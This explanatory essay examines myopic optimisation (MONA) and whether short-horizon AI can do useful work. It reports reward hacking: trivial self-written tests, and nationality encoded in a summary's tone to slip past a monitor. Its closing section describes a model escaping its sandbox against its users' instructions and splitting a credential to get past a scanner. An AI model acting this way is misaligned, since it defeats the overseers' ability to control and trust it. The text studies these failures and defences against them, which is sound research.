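### Writing code and its tests

In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, and another language model rated whether they were valid and correct. Gemini then wrote the program and was scored on the share of its own tests that the program passed. Both kinds of training used the same rewards. The rating of the tests served as the approval.

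The rating counted for a tenth as much as the score for the program. Suppose thorough tests get a rating of 0.9, but the best program the agent can write passes only 60% of them. Trivial tests get 0.8, and the agent can pass them all. In ordinary training, the total reward is 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 for thorough tests and 0.08 + 1 = 1.08 for trivial ones, so training favours trivial tests. MONA trains the first step on the rating alone, which contributes 0.09 for thorough tests and 0.08 for trivial ones, so it favours thorough tests.

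The agents behaved much as this example suggests. The agent with ordinary training learned to write the same easy test ten times. On a sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agents received a lower measured reward but did better on tests they had not written.

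The result depends partly on the model that rated the tests. In a June 2025 interview with David Lindner, who worked on MONA, Daniel Filan pointed out that trivial tests can be correct. If the model rated tests only on correctness, MONA would give the agent no reason to avoid trivial ones. Lindner replied that the model probably also rated more comprehensive tests slightly higher, much as a human reviewer would.

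The experiment also provides little evidence on whether myopic training can teach new skills. Gemini was already good at this kind of problem, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Some of what it learned was probably to stop acting like one.

### Reviewing loan applications

In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned the applicant's nationality. The researchers generated the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

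MONA reached roughly this limit. The agent given ordinary training exceeded it, although its summaries almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when they were Welsh. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent then did much worse, while the MONA agent was unaffected.

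However, the overseer supplied very little foresight here. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent still encoded nationality secretly. The MONA agent's training did not reward it for including the facts its later decision would need. Lindner told Filan that the agent probably succeeded because the applications were short and the model repeated most of the relevant facts. He would expect worse results with a long application and a strict limit on the summary.

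The MONA agent might also have come to use nationality by accident. If its summaries happened to contain a trace of nationality, the second step would get more reward by learning to detect it. Lindner thought stronger training might have produced this result.

### Pushing boxes past a camera

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, tests outside foresight more directly. An agent on a four-by-four grid has to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the attempt when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both.

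The researchers computed the approval from a policy that pushes in exactly one box by the quickest route. An action's approval was the value this policy assigned to the resulting position. Blocking the camera earned no extra approval, because the policy would never use the opportunity to push in a second box.

Farquhar and colleagues then varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps whose rewards counted in training. With accurate approval, a horizon of one was enough to produce the intended behaviour. With a long enough horizon, the agent blocked the camera. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, because every move except the final push only reduced its reward by 0.01. So in this task, the overseer's foresight replaced the agent's own.

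The larger the random errors added to the approval, the longer the horizon the agent needed to perform well. A move in the wrong direction typically adds two steps, which lowers the reward by 0.02 points. If the approval for each of two moves has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the worse move gets the higher approval about 44% of the time. A longer horizon helps because the agent then also considers the real reward for pushing in a box.

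Even with large errors, some horizons produced good performance without hacking. Lindner gave 5 to 15 steps as an example. But he called random noise a fairly harmless kind of error, and an overseer who consistently favoured the first steps of a hack could do more damage.

MONA also worked when the researchers trained a neural network instead of calculating the best action for every position. One network started with a policy that always blocked the camera, and it unlearned the hack during MONA training, so MONA must do more than keep an agent from discovering hacks.

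A longer horizon can worsen performance, even if the agent knows every reward exactly. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts only the first reward takes the first path and ends with 91 points. An agent that counts the first two compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. An agent that counts all three takes the first path. Farquhar and colleagues use a task of this kind to explain why they cannot prove that a shorter horizon is always safer or less capable.

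### Strategies the overseer cannot recognise

With perfect approval, MONA finds the best possible policy, for the same reason that always choosing the highest-valued action is optimal when an agent knows the exact value of every action. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that the agent does at least as well as an imperfect overseer if the approval correctly predicts how well the overseer would do after each action.

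For example, a consultant might habitually recommend a plan worth 6, but correctly value another at 8 when someone shows it to her. An agent that copied her would recommend the first plan, while a MONA agent would recommend the second. Lindner is optimistic for a similar reason, saying that he often recognises a good research proposal he would not have thought of himself.

The agent will not learn a good strategy if the overseer can't recognise its first steps as good. If nationality had been a legitimate clue in the loan task and the overseer had failed to see its value, MONA's score of about 0.4 would reflect a capability loss of up to 0.6 points.

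The best-known example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Farquhar and colleagues say the move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. They think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. In Go this would be a pure loss, since the rules define winning exactly. Elsewhere, a surprising strategy with a high score may be exploiting a mistake in the reward, and an overseer who cannot follow the strategy can't tell whether it is.

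Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that move 37 is a good example. In the video of the match, Lee thought hard about the move, and the commentators seemed to understand it after some study. Filan thinks some of the new opening moves discovered by programs are better examples, because a person may see the point of such a move only after playing the game forward about ten moves. He proposed training a Go program with approval based on a strong amateur's judgment of positions, to see how far the program could surpass the amateur. This experiment would measure how much performance is lost under MONA much better than arguments about a single move.

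Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can usually still notice and correct reward hacking. They developed it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. A developer using it has to decide how much work counts as one step. Lindner suggests letting an agent work for perhaps an hour instead of a day before someone judges its approach. The step should be as long as possible without giving the agent time to do irreparable harm. He says the usual method of training chatbots on human ratings of single replies is already a form of MONA by this standard.

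### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer could judge steps more accurately by waiting to see what they lead to, but this can bring the hacking back. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a separate model that was not learning, let it make the decision, and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone. The separate model responded to the tone without recognising it as a code, and its better decisions led to more approval for the summary.

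The training was still myopic, since the agent received no reward from its own later step. But the approval now included the benefit of the hack. If the overseer waited until the whole task was finished and used the final reward as approval, MONA would be the same as ordinary training.

Predictions can cause the same problem. Suppose the overseer asks a prediction market how well a loan summary will do. Traders who notice the hidden code will predict a high reward, and they don't have to explain why. The overseer then approves the hack without knowing that it exists.

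In the interview, Filan argued that the danger arises when an overseer foresees the reward from a hack without understanding the method. For example, an overseer might let an agent set up a company because they correctly expect it to be profitable, without realising that it will make its money dishonestly. An overseer who does not foresee the reward has no reason to approve the hack's first step, and one who foresees both the reward and the method will reject it. Lindner thought such cases would be uncommon when a person simply thinks a plan through, but agreed that they could arise with prediction markets.

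### Approval that a program has to learn

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly. A real overseer would have less to work from. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect policy with two simple classifiers. One learned to predict from a step the probability that the attempt would end in the intended behaviour, and the other learned to predict the probability that it would end in a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

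| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The 99.9% and 11.9% figures are not comparable. The first two rows come from data the DeepMind team released, with about a million training steps per run. Heath's best run had 1,536 steps, and he mostly trained one agent per setting. His agent may have failed because the classifiers gave it poor guidance or because it had too little training. The absence of hacking is also weak evidence, since an agent that can hardly push a box into the hole has little chance to hack.

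The original experiments have limits. Both language-model tasks last only two steps. A third task, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, but the agents only tried this and never settled on it, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent. Lindner said in 2025 that the team had hoped to test MONA in realistic settings but had not managed to, partly because reinforcement learning over many steps was hard to get working with the language models of the time.

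### Does far-sighted approval teach the agent to plan?

Richard Ngo argued in 2020, before MONA, that myopic training does not make an agent think myopically. An agent can better predict which action a far-sighted overseer will approve if it works out where each action leads.

Part of his case is mathematical. Let M(s, a) be the full score that a myopic agent receives for an action, including any approval. Now give an ordinary, far-sighted agent the reward

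R = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. The total future reward from an action is then exactly M(s, a), because the amount subtracted at each step equals the value of what follows. The two agents therefore have the same best policy.

The five-step corridor with 10 points at the end shows how this works. With γ = 0.9, an overseer who knows the value of each step would give these scores:

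| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic agent's score, M | 6.6 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| Equivalent ordinary reward, R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Either agent would do well by working out which way leads to the end of the corridor, so both kinds of training can reward the same planning.

This does not contradict the MONA experiments, because the two agents there received the same rewards rather than equivalent ones. In the coding example, Ngo's formula (with γ = 1) would change the ordinary agent's first reward from 0.09 to −0.51 for thorough tests, and from 0.08 to −0.92 for trivial ones. With the scores for the programs added, the totals would be 0.09 and 0.08, so the ordinary agent would no longer gain from trivial tests. But to make this correction, a designer would have to know how much each set of tests would be worth later.

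Ngo also argued that approval makes the overseer's job much harder. The designers of AlphaGo only had to program a check for who had won. If they had needed to judge each move in advance, he thought, the project would have taken years or decades longer. Similarly, an overseer who cannot tell whether an agent's email is good can wait for the reply before giving an ordinary reward, but myopic training requires a judgment when the agent sends it.

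He also did not think approval would prevent manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book, and may be persuaded by the propaganda she imagines. If she can't predict the later paragraphs in that much detail, she also can't approve other plans that depend on details, such as making a particular bolt months before a rocket needs it.

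Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA, agreed that myopic training is unlikely to produce myopic thinking, and that training on approval is a serious handicap if people can specify the right reward. He defended approval because he thought mistakes in it are less dangerous than mistakes in a reward. An agent searches for whatever scores highest, so a small mistake in its reward can lead it to a disastrous strategy. A small mistake in approval is less likely to do so, because the overseer would have to approve each step of the disaster. For example, a program playing a boat-racing game went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Shah argued that a person judging each action would not have approved of the circling.

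Shah conceded that a person giving ordinary rewards could have stopped the boat too, but he thought people are better at judging actions than at assigning rewards. He also thought an overseer with help from AI systems could know more than the agent it trains. He pointed out that someone has to predict distant consequences in any case, since nobody can wait a hundred years to give feedback.

When Filan raised Ngo's argument in the interview, Lindner accepted that a manipulative agent could get the highest possible score under MONA. He thought training was unlikely to produce one, because the early steps of a hack usually look odd to the overseer and earn less approval than a sensible alternative. The three experiments support his view for simple hacks, but they don't test an agent that already understands its overseer and is trying to influence the approval it receives.

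The experiments also reveal little about how much cognitive myopia would hurt a system's performance. In the simplest version of Camera Dropbox, an agent with a horizon of one does no planning, so the task shows that such a system can succeed if another program has already worked out the value of every position. The Gemini agents kept whatever ability to think ahead they had before training, and Farquhar and colleagues did not measure how much the agents used it. If those agents did well partly by planning, a cognitively myopic system would do worse with the same approval.

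### Copying a far-sighted person

A designer can also train a system to copy what a far-sighted person would do at each step. The training score depends only on how closely the system's output matches the person's, so nobody has to judge the consequences of the system's actions. The chess networks trained on search results get much of their foresight this way.

Evan Hubinger argued, in reply to Ngo, that a myopic imitator could compete with other systems on long tasks because the person it copies chooses each step with the distant future in mind, even though the imitator only tries to match the present step. He also thought this would avoid the manipulation in the novel-writing example. An overseer who reads the agent's paragraphs might fall for propaganda, but if she writes her own next paragraph and a program measures the difference, the agent loses points for any propaganda she would not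 have written.

A perfect copy of one person would be no more capable than that person, so Hubinger had a stronger target in mind, an imaginary person who can ask questions of copies of herself, each of whom can consult further copies. A large enough group could divide a hard problem into manageable parts. Ngo doubted that systems trained this way would keep up with those trained by other methods.

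The main objection is that far-reaching plans require far-reaching reasoning somewhere. If the person being imitated is pursuing a goal, a good imitator may need to work out how she would pursue it. Ngo asked what in the training would favour working this out over pursuing the goal directly. Another participant in the discussion saw no significant difference between a system that plans ahead and one that myopically imitates such a system.

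Hubinger replied that a system that imitates a person and a system that pursues her goal directly could behave differently even if their training looked the same. If she has an odd habit that makes her plans slightly worse, the imitator will copy it, while the other system will drop it.

Hubinger's imitator is myopic about its own score, but it may still have to reason about the future. A fully cognitively myopic system could copy a far-sighted choice only if it had learned to associate that choice with similar situations. It might reproduce an architect's usual foundations for a house without considering what they will support. For an unusual building, the right foundations depend on floors not yet built, so the imitator would have to work out the load or be told it.

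## Could short-horizon systems do most useful work?

Systems with short-term goals could probably do a large share of useful work, because people can often judge a finished product without waiting years to see its effects. But making the product often takes foresight, so systems that do not think ahead could do much less. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) made the case for short-term goals, and other researchers replied in detail.

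### Work that people can judge when it is finished

Barak and Edelman classify goals by how soon anyone can assess the result. A software developer, an architect or an artist makes something that others can evaluate on its own merits. The head of a company or a country chooses a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has tried it. Barak and Edelman count winning a chess game and picking shares to maximise next week's return as short-term goals, and maximising a company's market value over a decade as a long-term one.

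They were responding to the fear that an AI with long-term goals could take control away from people. They argue that this could happen only if such an AI were far more useful in several important fields than any AI without long-term goals. Otherwise people could use short-term AI to compete with it. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They expect AI to surpass people in many technical fields, but they doubt that the all-AI firm would have much of an advantage.

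One reason is that long tasks are hard to learn from. If an agent gets a reward only at the end, and any step might lead to a dead end, its chance of receiving a useful signal falls exponentially with the number of steps. An agent running a company also cannot return to an earlier point and try a different decision, as a chess program can.

Short-term training, by contrast, has plenty of data. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker takes in about 2 million tokens a year, while a future AI might train on a trillion. A worker would need about 500,000 years to take in that much (their essay says five million, apparently an arithmetic error). They therefore expect AI systems to acquire most of their abilities in training rather than on the job.

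### How chaos limits long plans

Their main argument is that the distant future is too unpredictable for superior intelligence to help much. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the present grows quickly. Suppose an error of size ε doubles every day, and a forecast is useless once the error reaches L. The forecast then lasts for

t = log₂(L/ε)

days. Measuring the present 1,000 times more accurately adds only about ten days, and another thousandfold improvement adds ten more.

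AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) illustrates the limit with three games. Most people already play noughts and crosses perfectly. In chess, computers have become much better than the best human players. In pinball, nobody can predict where the ball will go after more than a few bounces, however intelligent they are.

Barak and Edelman conclude that AI will have its greatest advantage at intermediate horizons, where simple rules no longer work but careful analysis still does. AI Impacts, a research group, accepts part of this argument but points out that finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system may still take great skill. The benefit of additional intelligence therefore declines, but the skill needed to do as well as possible does not. The group also doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligent AI, since people are bad at many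 things that are not inherently unpredictable.

An agent can sometimes influence a chaotic system without predicting it far ahead. A pinball player can aim away from the parts of the table where the ball bounces most wildly. Anyone trying to control the weather would have to adjust their actions every day as the uncertainty grew. Planning a short way ahead and replanning often may suit such tasks, but the agent still has to consider what its next action will do.

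### The adviser and the chief executive

Barak and Edelman compare two ways a company could use AI to make strategic decisions. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to increase market share. The directors can follow this reasoning, decide for themselves and check later whether market share has grown.

An AI chief executive would choose the company's whole strategy. Its reasons might resemble those for a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by working through an enormous number of moves and replies. The company would benefit only if it followed the strategy to the end, so the directors would have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such elaborate strategies work outside games, and they think sensible boards would refuse to follow one blindly.

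But even the adviser's suggestion involves foresight. Suppose the product costs £10 to make. Selling 1,000 at £12 earns £2,000 this month, while selling 3,000 at £9 loses £3,000. A system that considered only this month's profit would never recommend the lower price. The recommendation makes sense because someone has judged that market share now will bring profit later. Once a person has chosen market share as the measure, a short-sighted system can pursue it, much as an agent can act on a value function that somebody else computed.

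Barak later proposed a definition along these lines, calling a strategy purely long-term if it does not count as progress on any combination of short-term measures. His argument is strongest against such strategies and weaker against an AI that is better than people at choosing which measure to pursue. The essay describes that choice as a large part of what great chief executives do by intuition.

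### What the Swedish scores show

Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance exams, from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, as evidence that long-term decisions depend less on intelligence.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
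| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |

Political and business leaders scored lower than the professionals. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

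The table also contains evidence against them. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the firm, and running a larger firm presumably requires decisions that affect more people over a longer time. The heads of the largest firms scored almost the same as lawyers. Another participant in the discussion cited research using the same Swedish data, which found that chief executives with higher scores ran larger companies and earned more, although the effect was modest.

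Intelligence can also be useful in a job even when the most intelligent candidate isn't the best choice. Suppose intelligence and charisma are equally useful to a chief executive. One candidate is two standard deviations above average in intelligence and average in charisma, while another is one above in intelligence and two above in charisma. The firm should choose the second. AI Impacts thinks a trade-off like this could explain the Swedish results.

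Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, called this the weakest part of the essay. He said that chief executives also depend on experience and on abilities the test doesn't measure well, and that companies don't always choose the best candidate. He took their high pay as a sign that their ability matters a good deal. The scores also come only from people, so they are weak evidence about an AI with abilities far outside the human range. Barak acknowledged that he could not rule out a sudden advantage at that level, but he saw no evidence for one.

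### Plans that rely on growth

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, objected to the use of chaos theory. The theory's standard result, she wrote, is that a system with a bounded range of states eventually loses all trace of where it started. Wealth and technology are not close to any such bound, and both have grown for a long time, so a plan to accumulate them can succeed even if nobody can predict the events along the way.

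For example, an economy that grows at 3% a year for 50 years ends up 63% larger than one that grows at 2%. A government could choose policies to raise growth without needing to foresee any particular recession.

Barak replied that the future has a predictable part, which a simple rule describes well, and a chaotic part, which is noise in the long run. Complicated rules are more sensitive to noise, so simple ones work better over long periods. Kosoy answered that the world contains processes on many timescales. A planner can start with the slow ones and work backwards to decide what to do about the fast ones.

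This exchange does not rule out valuable long plans. Barak argues that the good ones are simple enough for people to make, so an AI would gain little by making them instead. A cognitively myopic system could not make even a simple long plan, so someone else would have to make it.

### Judging the work or its results

Christiano agreed that short, well-defined decisions will probably suit AI best. He mainly objected that a company may not be able to keep its systems focused on short-term goals.

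Suppose a company trains an AI to write code. The company can judge the work by reading the code and the AI's explanation, or by running the code to see how it performs and what users report in the first hour. Christiano thought that judging only the process, without running the code, might handicap the AI even at short tasks. Running an engineer's code is a very useful way to evaluate it, especially when the engineer knows more than the evaluator. He did not know how large the handicap would be, and DeepMind's MONA experiments, described in the last section, did not measure it for expert work.

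Judging results causes a different problem, because the AI can earn a high score by altering the logs or faking user reports. If the company finds out a week later, it may penalise the AI in training. The AI might then learn not to tamper, or it might learn to tamper only in ways that nobody would notice within a week. In the second case, the company has unintentionally lengthened the AI's horizon from an hour to a week. Christiano put the chance of a significant tampering problem at about 40%, which he called a wild guess.

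One reply was that businesses would take such tampering seriously because it would hurt their profits. Christiano expected them to respond, but feared they would train away the tampering they could see and leave its cause in place.

### Short-term goals and short-sighted thinking

An engineer's goal may end when the design for a bridge is finished. Barak and Edelman note that others can test the design for stability before anyone builds the bridge, so nobody has to wait 50 years to judge it. But the engineer still has to anticipate decades of traffic, rust and wind.

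A cognitively myopic system could do part of this job by relying on other people's foresight, for example by looking up the steel thickness that a building code requires. It could also propose many designs and let a testing program reject those that would fail, but random proposals for an unusual bridge would rarely pass.

Winning a chess game is a short-term goal by Barak and Edelman's definition, yet AlphaZero was rated almost 700 points lower without search.

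Their argument therefore supports limits on a system's goals much better than limits on its reasoning. It even suggests that cognitive myopia would make AI substantially less useful, because they expect AI to be most useful over intermediate horizons, which are long enough for planning to matter.

The distinction also explains one of their examples. A language model could reduce its average error by writing "blah" endlessly, because after ten or so repetitions the next "blah" is easy to predict. Suppose the first ten each add 10 units of error and the rest add none, while ordinary text adds 3 units per word. Repetition would then produce less total error in any passage longer than 33 words. GPT-3 does not do this because training on existing text can teach a model to anticipate later words but does not reward it for making them predictable.

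### Dividing work into steps

If people could divide a long task into short ones, a short-sighted system might do each part. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* describes dividing tasks this way as the fundamental problem in building systems that learn from feedback on their methods. Each short task must make sense on its own, so that a person can demonstrate or judge it. The system may also do the dividing, which then becomes another task to judge.

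Dividing the work requires foresight. Suppose one programmer writes a module that stores prices in pounds, and another writes a module that reads them as pence. Each module passes its own tests, but together they charge customers a hundredth of the right amount. Somebody has to anticipate the problem and specify the unit before the work begins.

Barak suggested that a company could use separate AI systems to propose a feature, write the code, test it and evaluate the result. Each would have its own measurable objective, such as finding as many bugs as possible. Christiano agreed that companies would probably divide work this way, but he thought they would have to train the systems together. He compared the arrangement to laypeople supervising senior engineers who care only about looking good that day. Two such engineers might disagree about a design, and the laypeople could not reliably tell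 who was right.

### Which jobs suit a short-sighted system?

The table sorts six jobs by how much foresight they need and whether people can evaluate each step separately. No experiment has compared myopic and ordinary systems across these jobs, so every placement involves some judgement. No direct test supports the placements marked "mainly judgement".

| Job | Foresight needed | Can people judge the steps separately? | Basis |
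|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Little | Mostly | Mainly judgement |
| Code repair | Little to moderate | Yes, with good tests | Related experiment |
| Experimental design | Moderate | Partly | Related experiment |
| Large software project | High at the start | Partly, after someone divides it | Mainly judgement |
| Negotiation | High over a few exchanges | Rarely | Mainly judgement |
| Running a business | High, within the limits of prediction | Partly, with chosen measures | Disputed evidence |

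**Translation** needs little foresight because the whole source text is available from the start. But a system translating "the car" into French still has to anticipate the noun's gender, because it writes "la" before "voiture". The smaller open models that wrote "a" before "accountant" would probably make similar mistakes. Keeping terms consistent through a book depends more on memory than foresight.

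**Code repair** often comes with tests that immediately show whether a change works. The MONA agents did well at coding without rewards from later steps, but they wrote short new programs instead of repairing old ones, and they may have planned internally. A repair can pass every test but still make the next change harder.

**Experimental design** benefits from looking ahead because each result affects which experiment to do next. In the search for NIPS papers described earlier, the greedy method found 89% as many papers as looking three steps ahead. The loss could be greater if each experiment took months and a laboratory could run only a few. A reviewer can check a design for errors in advance, but the design's value depends partly on the experiments that follow.

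A large software project needs most of its foresight early. A reader commented on Barak and Edelman's essay that a long-term plan helps an engineer choose the right architecture and can distinguish a great engineer from a good one. As an example from mathematics, the reader said that the usefulness of Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture was not obvious until Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

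**Negotiation** involves another party who responds to every offer and often has opposing interests. Suppose a supplier can accept £100 now or ask for £120, which the buyer will accept in the next round with 90% probability. Asking is worth £108 on average, but a system that considers only the current round would take the £100. Planning very far ahead may add little, however. AI Impacts argues that parts of the brain behave chaotically, so even an excellent simulation of a person could not predict all their responses. DeepMind's auction experiment, the closest test, was inconclusive.

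Many of the decisions in running a business suit short-term measures, but a few do not. A myopic system could adjust prices or delivery routes every day, but someone else would have to decide whether to build a factory. The Swedish scores do not establish how much an AI would add to those larger decisions.

### What developers have chosen

One participant in a related discussion pointed out that better planning is valuable all the way from minutes to years. Each developer therefore has a reason to extend the horizon a little, even though no company needs an AI that plans a billion years ahead. Another commenter suggested that almost everyone might use long-horizon systems even if their advantage were equivalent to only 50% more computing power.

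Developers have been moving towards longer tasks. KLong, described earlier, got more time for each attempt as its training went on. METR's time horizon rose at least fourfold between GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though better execution may explain much of the increase. Rohin Shah said in a June 2026 interview that reinforcement learning was then running over periods of a week at most. He expected models trained this way to seek short-term reward instead of developing ambitious long-term goals.

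OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes both the value and the risk of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited internal use, it also took actions that OpenAI had not anticipated in its existing tests.

In one case, the model was trying to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its users told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the public benchmark's instructions said to use GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model doing the training spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment that was supposed to block outside access, and then published its work. Earlier models had given up at this point.

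In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access credential in its code. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces that the program rejoined when it ran. The model wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

Splitting the credential was useful only because of the later step. A cognitively myopic agent would have had no reason to do it unless it had already learned to do so as a habit. The sandbox escape is a less clear case, because an agent can make repeated attempts without planning far ahead.

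OpenAI concluded that checking individual actions was not enough, because a series of acceptable steps could produce an unacceptable result. It paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged those they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

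All of this happened in tasks that Barak and Edelman would call short-term. The model was trying to finish a piece of research or solve an assigned problem, not to gain power over years. A short-term goal therefore does not prevent an agent from planning how to get around a restriction.
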